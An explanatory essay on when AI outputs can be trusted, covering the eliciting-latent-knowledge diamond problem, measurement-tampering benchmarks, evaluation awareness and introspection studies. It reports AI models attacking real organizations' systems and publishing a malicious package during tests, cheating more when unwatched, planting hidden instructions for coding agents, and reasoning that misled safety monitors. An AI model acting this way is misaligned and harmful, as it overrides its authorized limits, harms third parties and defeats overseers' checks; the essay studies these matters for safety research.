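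His example of an unreliable program is a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photos to sort people into criminals and non-criminals. It did well in testing, with an AUROC of 0.954. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen criminal a higher score than a randomly chosen non-criminal, so guessing would score 0.5. Durán describes the network as classifying about 95% of the faces correctly, which isn't quite the same thing. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the first result wasn't due to overfitting.

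Durán denies that high predictive accuracy is enough. Ptolemy's model made accurate predictions although it was badly wrong about how planets move, and programmers can raise an accuracy score by choosing the data and settings carefully. Also, the labels recorded only whether a person was wanted for or convicted of a crime, so at best the network learned to predict that.

Comparing explanations can lead to the same verdict. The network might have scored well because faces reveal criminality, or because the two sets of photos differed in some other way. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes a well-known case in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Wu and Zhang tried to allow for lighting, angle and clothing. But their test with random labels couldn't detect a misleading cue in the photos, because randomizing the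 labels breaks their link with that cue as well as with faces.

### When one error outweighs a good record

Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity, raised another objection to relying on frequencies. Suppose a face-recognition program correctly identifies hundreds of suspects but then places an innocent person at a murder scene. The error hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys thinks such errors, which he calls statistically insignificant but serious, can be a reason to stop calling the program reliable.

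Durán's example is the European rocket Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after its first launch. Its navigation software tried to store a 64-bit number for horizontal velocity in 16 bits, and the number was too big to fit. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

Durán replies that these errors happen when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. For Ariane 5, the missing indicator was a formal check of the reused module. On this account, a serious error shows that people had less reason to trust the program than they thought, but it doesn't refute reliabilism.

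This seems right about Ariane 5, since the engineers could have done the check. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to trust an AI system before anything has gone wrong, because she may not know which indicator is missing. The Ariane 4 record was also good evidence about Ariane 4. The definition of reliability must specify the conditions of use, and an opaque system makes it hard to tell which changes in conditions matter.

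### Instruments and experts

An AI system that answers "The room is empty" resembles an instrument in some ways and an expert in others. Eamon Duede argued in 2022 that people consider instruments and experts reliable for different kinds of reasons, and that they rely on deep learning for reasons of neither kind.

People usually trust an instrument because somebody designed it to respond to a particular quantity and can explain how it does so. The maker of a mercury thermometer, for example, uses the fact that mercury expands when it gets hotter. The designers of a neural network choose a training procedure, and that procedure, rather than the designers, determines the details of how the network responds to a picture of a storeroom.

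An expert's brain is as opaque as any neural network, but an expert can give reasons, answer objections and be fired for getting things wrong. Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that scientists' dependence on opaque AI challenges the usual account of how they rely on one another, which is that they have to trust people who can be held accountable for what they say. An AI system can't be held accountable, and if the people who run it don't understand its output, they aren't in a good position to vouch for it either.

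Both contrasts are less sharp than they look. Regnault found good reasons to trust air thermometers without settling what heat is, so people can sometimes trust an instrument without a theory of how it works. A computational reliabilist could say that the engineers who test an AI system are accountable for their tests, even if they can't explain a particular answer.

Experts also differ from instruments in that they can know the truth and say something else, perhaps because an employer would prefer it. When a thermometer is wrong, nothing inside it registers the right temperature. So when an AI system gives a false report, it may matter whether its internal states carried the correct information.

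### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed this problem with a story about a diamond. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. "Latent" knowledge here is information in an AI system about things its users can't observe.

A diamond is in a vault with a camera and a complicated set of machines for stopping thieves. An AI system controls the machines. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The system then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people.

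Some of these sequences keep the diamond safe. In others, a thief swaps it for a fake or puts a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video looks just as good. The predictor couldn't correctly predict a video of the picture unless its calculations somehow reflected that the picture was there. So Christiano and colleagues suggest training a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

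People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, hoping that a reporter that answers these correctly will also answer correctly in harder cases. But two different kinds of reporter would pass the training. A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's internal states that represents the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

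| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the video shows it | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it, and the video shows an empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it after clumsily taping a photograph to the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it, and no viewer could tell | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first three. Both reporters answer all of these correctly, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is 1, and a million more such cases wouldn't change the odds between the reporters. If the people labeling the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake.

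One could try to collect cases like the fourth. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result herself. This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who thinks of every trick a human operator could have used. Such a reporter would still fail when the AI system uses a trick that depends on physics no human understands. If AI assistants teach people the new physics, the reporter can simulate these better-informed people, and it will go wrong only when a trick depends on something they can't learn.

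### What the vat and the vault have in common

The reporter's record fits both a direct translator and a human simulator, much as a person's experiences fit both the ordinary world and Vogel's computer. In both debates, choosing between the two explanations has to depend on something besides how well they fit the evidence.

The two main arguments for believing in an ordinary world rather than a vat are weaker when applied to an AI's reports. One is Huemer's argument that a vat theory must add an unlikely motive to predict an ordinary life. The hypothesis that the reporter is a human simulator needs no such addition, because the trainers reward the reporter for matching what people say, which is what a human simulator does.

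The other argument, that the ordinary-world hypothesis is simpler than its rivals, may not carry over to AI reports, because the direct translator may well be more complicated than the human simulator. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, which is large but stays the same size however sophisticated the predictor becomes. A direct translator has to connect human concepts with the predictor's own representations. If the predictor represents the vault as a collection of atoms, working out whether there is a diamond on the pedestal takes a long calculation, and it would take longer still if the predictor used something more basic than atoms. Developers who made the reporter as simple as possible could therefore end up with the human simulator.

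However, developers can examine the mechanism behind the reports, which the woman can't do from inside the vat. They can read every number in the predictor, change some of them, and see how the reporter's answers change.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of using this access. For example, developers could penalize a reporter for relying on late steps in the predictor's calculation. A human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed the video, while a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred that the diamond is gone. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, although the theft itself is still undecided. A human simulator could therefore answer that the diamond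 is safe before a direct translator could answer at all.

They also suggest comparing answers across similar cases. A human simulator might report tampering in one case but not in a nearly identical one, just because a wire is visible in the first. The developers could treat this inconsistency as a warning sign, though a better simulator might give consistent answers.

Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how likely these failures are. They look for a method that would work in the worst case, so they drop a proposal as soon as they can describe a situation where it fails. Showing that a human simulator *could* arise is much easier than showing that training usually produces one. But a developer who has only the reporter's record can't tell whether it is a human simulator.

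### Why more cameras may not help

A natural response is to install more sensors, which might reveal that a fake diamond has the wrong weight or that a rigged camera shows something different from a second one. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to have many independent sensors, but they would rather not have to keep adding them to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

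With gas detectors, the danger was common-cause failure. Here the common cause might be an AI system that searches for sequences of actions to make all the sensors look right. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* explains how several uses of extra sensors could fail against such a system.

Developers could keep some sensors secret during training and show their readings only to the people who label the data. But if the system can find these sensors, or guess where people would put them, the human simulator can predict their readings too and report what a person would conclude from all the sensors.

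They could also train the system to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, and then ask about thousands of sensors nobody has built. But every description in training came with a real sensor, so when the system can tell that a described sensor doesn't exist, its most accurate prediction might be that someone typed something odd into the dataset. Even the correct answer might be useless, because if the system would have found and rigged a sensor in that spot, the sensor would have shown a picture of a safe diamond.

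A third idea is to look for an experiment that would expose a fraud. But an experiment can also create evidence of fraud in an honest room, for example by breaking the camera. Developers could try to tell the two apart by the experiment's length, assuming that uncovering existing tampering takes fewer steps than tampering from scratch. The Alignment Research Center gives an invented case in which tampering that took 10*N* + 100 steps takes *N* steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps takes only 10 to undo, so a short experiment exposes it. But tampering that took 3,100 steps would take 300 to undo, which is more than the 200 steps needed to tamper with an untouched room, so this test would rate the more thoroughly rigged room as safer than an honest one.

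These examples assume a very capable system, and the center claims only that such failures are possible. A second camera and a pressure mat would probably be well worth having in the guard's storeroom, because a burglar would have to defeat both, and the system that reads them may be unable to interfere with either.

### Did the reading arise in the usual way?

Paul Christiano and Mark Xu later turned to a method that examines what produces each reading, described in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers first collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and people are confident it is really there. They then look for an explanation, in terms of the predictor's internal calculations, of why it predicts a picture of a diamond in those cases. When the predictor predicts such a picture again, they check whether the same explanation applies.

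Normally, the image stays the same from one frame to the next because light keeps bouncing off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a perfect copy between two frames, the image still stays the same, but only because somebody studied the diamond and built something that looks like it. The method should flag this case even if nobody watching the video would notice.

There may be many usual reasons, and a few bad ones may have slipped into the training data. The center proposes choosing a small number ε larger than the share of cases with bad causes. A set of reasons counts as possibly complete if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases. If some possibly complete set fails to explain a new reading, the method treats the reading as suspect.

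As an invented example, let ε = 0.1%, and suppose the diamond appeared on camera in the training cases because nobody tried to steal it (90%), because the machines stopped a thief (9.99%), or because of undetected tampering (0.01%). The first two reasons together cover 99.99% of cases, more than the required 99.9%, so the method flags a new reading that is due to tampering. It accepts a reading that is due to a stopped thief, because the other two reasons cover only 90.01%.

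Now suppose thieves were much rarer in training, so that nobody tried to steal the diamond in 99.94% of cases and the machines stopped a thief in only 0.05%. The first reason, that nobody tried to steal the diamond, now covers enough cases by itself. So the method will flag a clever defense against a thief just as it flags tampering, even though the diamond is safe.

The center suggests reducing such false alarms with a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the training cases, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is there. After a clever defense, they still agree for that reason, but if a thief rigs both sensors, they agree because of the tampering. This is Reichenbach's common-cause reasoning, with the advantage that developers may be able to trace the cause inside the predictor.

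The method applies inference to the best explanation to each report separately, so it doesn't require concluding that the source is reliable in general. It does require an account of what counts as an explanation of a neural network's behavior, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it doesn't yet have an adequate one. The Center also thinks there is a good chance that such explanations will be impossible to find for the behaviors that matter.

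### Testing the idea on language models

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the story of the diamond into an experiment. They built four datasets of texts, each text paired with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements were always right in part of each dataset, but in the rest they were sometimes all positive even though the outcome hadn't occurred. The task was to train a language model to pick out those cases without telling it which ones they were.

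One dataset consists of short computer programs in which a "vault" holds a "diamond". Some lines of code protect the diamond and others are meant to remove it. Three measurements then test how shiny the vault's contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. A program might remove the diamond, leave a rock that is just as hard, and alter the vault so that it passes the other two tests.

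In another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to make a certain profit by a deadline. In some stories, the system instead plans to fool an auditor, for instance with a forged bank website. GPT-4 also supplied the measurements by predicting what the auditor would find if they checked the bank's website, phoned the bank or analyzed the transactions. A third dataset uses passages that a writer must revise under a list of conditions, and the model has to work out whether a passage met the last condition. The measurements record whether the revised text has features that meeting this condition would have added, but other revisions can add similar features.

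Roger and colleagues scored each method by AUROC, using only texts whose measurements were all positive. A score of 1 means the method always ranks a real success above a fake one. The diamond dataset illustrates why they didn't use accuracy. Of the 20,000 training examples in its less trustworthy part, 8,000 are real successes and 2,000 are fakes. Someone who believed the measurements whenever all three were positive would be right 80% of the time but score only 0.5 on AUROC, because she would treat real and fake successes alike.

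A model trained on the true answers easily learned to tell real diamonds from fakes. The difficulty was getting a model to make that distinction when the training data didn't reward it. On most of the datasets, the methods Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines but fell short of the best possible performance.

This was an early test, and the researchers wrote or generated the discrepancies themselves instead of training a system to tamper with its measurements. Small test cases may also be too easy. The Alignment Research Center says that, in some of the toy problems it proposes, there is little reason to expect a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator. Success on those problems would be weak evidence about systems for which the human simulator is easier to learn. Later researchers, including Alex Mallen and colleagues in 2024, have tested elicitation methods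 on language models with deliberately hidden knowledge.

### What training on answers can't guarantee

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. They distinguish between two kinds of answer a developer might want. A *truthful* answer is true, and an *honest* answer is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. A football referee relying on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false.

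People can reward an AI system only for answers they judge to be true. If they could reward it for answers that are actually true, that would seem to encourage honesty, because a system that pursues the reward would do best by giving its best guess. Friedl and colleagues prove that true and honest answers coincide for a sufficiently capable system that observes enough to work out the answer.

Let *D* be the system's answer and *E* the evaluator's best guess about the right answer. Let *Y*\* be the answer that is most probable given everything the system observes. Training could then produce a system that pursues either of two goals:

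- give the answer *Y*\*, so that *D* = *Y*\*;
- give the answer the evaluator would give, so that *D* = *E*.

Friedl and colleagues call a system with the second goal an evaluation simulator, because the evaluator need not be a human being. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

1. In every situation used in training, the evaluator's best guess is the right answer, so *E* = *Y*\*.
2. So the two goals favor the same answers throughout training.
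3. The training method may produce any system that performs as well as possible in training.
4. So it may produce an evaluation simulator.
5. In some situation outside training, the evaluator gets the answer wrong.
6. In that situation, the evaluation simulator gives the evaluator's wrong answer instead of the honest one.

So even perfect feedback during training doesn't guarantee honesty. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs as well as possible is an evaluation simulator, because an honest one would lose points whenever the evaluator was wrong.

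The argument depends mostly on step 3. A training method that happened to favor honest systems wouldn't satisfy this step, even if the feedback gave no reason to prefer them. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training will, or probably will, produce an evaluation simulator. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system. Friedl and colleagues leave open the possibility of providing feedback through interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network's internal states represent. But such methods would need testing too, since a developer has to know that they have found what the system represents as true and not, say, what it represents people as believing.

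The theorem also assumes, generously, that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. A predictor that represents only atoms might have no variable for "diamond," and it is then unclear what an honest answer about a diamond would be. Relaxing this assumption would probably make the developers' task harder.

### Having a model of the world and reporting it

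Another theorem can seem to support trust in capable systems. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues argued that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals requiring many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that the better the agent performs, the more accurate the model must be. In an earlier theorem, which Friedl and colleagues use in their own proofs, Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent must represent its environment's causal structure nearly correctly if it chooses nearly as well as possible however that environment changes.

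This makes success good evidence about what a system represents. It would be very hard to explain how a system protected the diamond from one new kind of thief after another if nothing inside it tracked thieves or the diamond. The argument from success has a similar form for perception, but it is stronger here because people can vary the tests and check the results themselves.

But a reporter's answers depend on its goal as well as its model. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The station's wind gauge jams and always reads "no wind." A system rewarded for being right about the weather should stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. But if the people who grade the answers see only the station's report and don't know that the gauge has jammed, a system that aims to satisfy them should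 answer "no wind." This second system may have just as accurate a model of the weather and the broken gauge, and it also needs an accurate model of what the graders will believe.

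## Whether an AI system's inputs come from the real world

An AI system's inputs can mislead it too. Suppose a message tells it to delete a company's old customer records. The company and its customers may be real, or a developer may have made them up to see what the system would do.

It is very unlikely that everything around a person is fake, but this is often true for an AI system, because developers routinely train and test these systems in simulated settings, with invented companies and colleagues and programs that stand in for real tools. So "this is not real" has a base rate, which is the share of similar episodes in which it is true. A system deciding whether to delete records needs to know whether doing so would hurt anyone outside a simulation. Chalmers would say that a table in a lifelong simulation is still a table, but that doesn't answer this question.

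### Why better tests weaken the evidence

Suppose nine in ten episodes like this one are simulated. Suppose also that 95% of the simulated ones, and none of the real ones, contain some giveaway, such as an inbox where every email arrived at exactly nine o'clock. The system searches the files and finds no giveaway. This result is certain in a real setting and has a 5% chance in a simulated one, so it is 20 times as likely if the setting is real. By Bayes's rule, the odds that the setting is real rise from 1:9 to 20:9, and the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.69.

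The test designers may then notice the flawed inboxes and fix them. If giveaways remain in only half of the tests, a search that finds none raises the probability that the inputs are real from 0.10 to only 0.18. If the designers remove every giveaway, the probability stays at 0.10 however long the system searches.

| Share of similar episodes that are simulated | Giveaways in 95% of tests | In 50% | In none |
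|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The entries give the probability that the setting is real after a search finds no giveaway. They depend heavily on which episodes count as similar. Once a company has released a model, a request for a soup recipe probably comes from a real user, whereas an instruction to break into a server, given to a model without its usual safeguards, comes from a test much more often.

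Designers of AI tests want to imitate ordinary use, whereas Huemer's case against the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis relied on the idea that few simulators would want to copy an ordinary life. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that environments that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the company has to keep improving them. One of its methods has a model continue real conversations from which identifying details have been removed. Even then, simulated tool responses can contain inconsistencies that reveal that it is a test.

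Realistic tests are better for the developer because a model can't behave differently in a test it doesn't recognize. But they also remove the evidence a model could use to recognize a real setting. If it then judges by which is more likely, it will treat real work as a test.

### How well models recognize tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and one way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often this reasoning mentions a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, did this with OpenAI in a September 2025 study. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says the figure rose from 2% for an early version of one model to 20.6% for a later version from the same training run. He thinks this increase came mostly from training the model to be more capable.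 In a separate, short training run, the researchers left out all the examples that mentioned testing, and the mentions still became more common.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions testing during safety tests and during real use, but warns that not mentioning a test isn't evidence that the model is unaware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines the internal states of six models. A simple classifier could use these states to tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the states differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects what the models do.

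Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them up to five questions about each, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure a model's performance. The models' AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three company families tested.

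An AUROC of 0.89 leaves a lot of doubt about a single case. If the scores for tests and for real use followed bell curves of the same width, a typical real transcript would get a score about 4.5 times as common among real transcripts as among tests. With nine in ten episodes simulated, that score raises the probability of a real setting only from 0.10 to 0.33. Some of what the models detected also had little to do with realism. Among real transcripts, the identity of the model that had written the answers explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. A model that can spot a test when asked may also not consider the possibility otherwise.

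Models also mistake real work for tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six OpenAI models in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. The test checked whether a model would respect a warning it came across while working. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

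For a model near the middle of both ranges, at 70% and 14%, about 17% of these statements will be false if half of its episodes are tests. That share rises to about 95% if only one episode in a hundred is a test.

### Does recognizing a test change what a model does?

Many people expect models to behave better when they recognize a test, and an experiment Hobbhahn describes supports this. A model acted covertly more often when researchers deleted remarks about testing from its reasoning, and less often when they inserted such remarks.

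Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite gap. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning included the correct guess that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8% when the guess was that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. The test cases and the real ones matched only roughly, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

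A newer model may react more strongly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a setting that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears.

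Other research finds smaller effects. In a study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), mentioning a test had little effect on what models did. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. It seems safest to conclude that models often recognize tests, and that the effect on their behavior depends on the model and on the purpose it attributes to the test.

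### Models that attacked real systems

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations during testing. It found three such incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. According to their prompts, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet.

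In this first account, Anthropic explained the attacks mainly by the models' false belief that real systems were part of the exercise. It added that a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a real one, because such exercises commonly include realistic details. This is the case in the table where the designers have removed the giveaways.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that partly withdrew this explanation. It now thought it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The evidence differs from model to model.

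In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but wrongly assumed that attacking it was an authorized part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

An internal research model mistook real systems for simulated ones for most of its run. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was using a complete replica. Later it found evidence that its target had nothing to do with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped its attack. Stopping may have been luck, since the model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's re-runs.

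The hardest case is Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Early on, it reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. The date was poor evidence because models learn from text written before their release, so in real use they should expect dates later than most of that text. Hobbhahn mentions that models are often confused about dates, and that test builders sometimes have to adapt to a model's false beliefs to make a test convincing.

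There are two ways to explain why Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. It may have believed this and attacked because of it. Or it may have been so set on finishing the task that it read the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Anthropic tested this by editing the evidence and re-running the model from that point. If the first explanation were right, clearer signs of a real setting should have made the model attack less. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but had no meaningful effect on what it did. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the earlier context, were also much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

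These results favor the second explanation, but they don't show that the model secretly knew the truth. Mythos 5 did stop when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that the setting was real, so whether the setting was real had some effect on its behavior. Anthropic describes the evidence from the model's internal states as weak.

The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic hadn't yet investigated it in the same depth, and its summary doesn't make clear whether the model believed its target was simulated.

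The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own tests between July 25 and 28. It ran one evaluation 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access in this case. AISI's technical paper, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, describes it as "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people."

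Repeating the situation in a safe setting doesn't fully resolve the uncertainty. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell whether they would have stopped in a real environment.

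A model's mistaken reasoning can also mislead the monitors that check it. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of dangerous behavior, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The monitors weren't independent of the model, just as the frozen sensors on the airliner weren't independent of one another.

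### Planted text and spoofed sensors

An AI system can be in a real setting and still receive a fake input. For example, someone might hide instructions in a web page or a file, hoping that an AI system will mistake them for its user's. Scientific American reports that some of the agents in the institute's tests planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems.

The wording of a message to an AI system is poor evidence of who wrote it, since anyone can type "This is a message from your user." Where the message appears is better evidence. A sentence inside a web page probably comes from somebody who can edit the page, and even someone who thinks messages should be trusted by default can accept that knowing this undercuts any claim that the sentence comes from the user.

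But a system that dismisses every unexpected instruction will also dismiss genuine ones. This may be why OpenAI's models did so badly when they guessed that the test was about planted instructions. If they mistook a real warning for a planted one, they would have thought ignoring it was the right answer.

Sensor data can be fake too. Suppose a burglar replaces the storeroom camera's feed with a recording of the empty room. The AI system could switch on the storeroom light and check whether the picture gets brighter. A recording wouldn't change, just as the jammed thermometer's reading wouldn't change in the fridge. A burglar who expected this could prepare a second recording with the light on, but would have to switch to it at the right moment, which is hard if the system checks at random times.

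This check works because a local deception leaves most of the world unchanged. In a fully simulated test, one program can produce both the light and the picture and make them agree. If the simulation is designed well, the system will have only the base rate to judge by.

### Acting as if the setting were real

An AI system can choose sensibly without first settling whether its setting is real. It can act as if the setting is real even when it thinks it probably isn't, just as people who handle guns treat every gun as loaded, including those they think are probably empty.

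Let *p* be the probability that the setting is real. Suppose that going ahead with an action would do harm *H* in a real setting and none in a simulated one, while holding back would cost *C* in a simulated setting, perhaps by failing the test, and nothing in a real one. Holding back is better on average when

$$p\,H>(1-p)\,C,\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If the harm is 100 times as bad as failing a test, the system should hold back whenever the probability of a real setting is above about 1%. If that probability is 0.10, attacking has an expected loss of 10*C* and holding back has an expected loss of 0.9*C*. So the system could correctly conclude that it is probably in a test and still be wrong to attack.

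Anthropic found several places in Mythos 5's reasoning where the model responded to signs of the real internet by concluding that its next step would work whether the setting was real or simulated. It should have checked whether the step would be acceptable in both cases.

A model that follows this rule will behave in tests much as it does in reality, which makes tests more informative about its conduct but less informative about its abilities. A developer who wants to know whether a model *can* carry out an attack needs it to try, and a cautious model may refuse. The rule is also little help in cases where holding back is dangerous in reality. If a system has to decide whether to sound a fire alarm, for example, acting as if the setting were real means sounding it.

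Developers can avoid part of this conflict by stating which systems a model is allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompts had set such limits. With clear limits, a model can check whether it has permission to attack a target, which is usually easier than finding out whether the target is real. Just telling a model "this is a simulation" is much less useful, because the statement can be wrong. In Anthropic's tests, the same prompts also said that there was no internet access, and a model that found this was false had good reason to doubt the rest.

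## What AI systems report about their own internal states

Anthropic first explained its models' attacks on real systems by what the models had written about their own beliefs, and later decided that it had relied on those statements too much. A guard who doubts the sentence "The room is empty" can open the storeroom. He has no such check on "I believe this is a simulation," because that sentence is about the system that produced it. The argument for believing it follows the same schema as before:

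1. A system outputs that it is in some internal state S, for example that it is unsure of its answer.
2. The system would output this if it were in S, detected S and reported it.
3. No rival hypothesis explains the output as well.
4. So the system is probably in S.

Step 3 is weak for language models, because there are at least four other ways to get the same sentence.

- Imitation. People constantly write "I'm not sure about this," and a language model learns to continue text as people would.
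- A trained persona. Developers train models to play an assistant with a certain manner, and a modest assistant expresses doubt whether or not anything in the model registers doubt.
- Cues in the prompt. If the user asks a famously hard question, its wording may be enough to produce an expression of doubt.
- An outsider's view. The model can read what it has written so far and predict what it will do next, as anyone else could. Three contradictory answers in a row suggest uncertainty to any reader.

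Asking again doesn't help to choose between these hypotheses, because a modest persona would give the same answer next time, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1. In *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro about itself, using five different wordings per question. Its answers scored as fairly consistent, but it failed all four tests of whether they would hold up when conditions changed. For example, it gave up its description of itself when told to. The study was tiny, with three questions, and the model graded its own answers, but it illustrates that consistent answers needn't be tied to anything inside the model.

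To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers have to change S and keep the prompt the same. The report should change too if it comes from S, but stay the same if it is a habit of speech. Putting the old thermometer in the fridge was a test of this kind. Researchers can't set a particular belief in a person's head, but they can overwrite the numbers inside a neural network.

### Lindsey's four criteria

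Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives four criteria that a report must meet to demonstrate introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description of the state is true | False claims produced by imitation or a persona |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | True claims learned by heart, and answers that follow from the prompt alone |
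| Internality | The state's influence doesn't run through the model's earlier output | Conclusions an outsider could draw from that output |
| Metacognitive representation | Something in the model registers the state before or while the model reports it | Words that the state produces directly |

If a model describes itself as a transformer-based language model only because developers trained it to, it meets the first criterion but not the second. A model that researchers have made obsessive about one subject may recognize the obsession after writing a few sentences, but a reader of those sentences could too, which is why Lindsey adds the third criterion.

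The fourth deals with a subtler case. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate the internal state that makes it output "love." The question prompts it to begin "I am thinking about," and the stimulation then makes it add "love." The statement is accurate and depends on that state, but the model could have produced it without first registering a thought about love.

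Lindsey asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. Stimulating the concept "love" doesn't directly produce the word "yes," so a correct answer seems to require an extra step. He considers this indirect evidence of metacognitive representation and doesn't claim to have demonstrated it.

### Concept injection

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text. Lindsey's method, concept injection, alters these numbers. With the concept of dust, it works like this:

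1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about dust" and record the activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. Do the same with many other words and subtract their average. The remaining numbers are specific to dust.
3. Start a new conversation. Explain that researchers can inject thoughts into the model, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. Add the numbers for dust, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at that layer while the model reads the last part of the prompt and answers.
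5. In control trials, ask the same question and add nothing.

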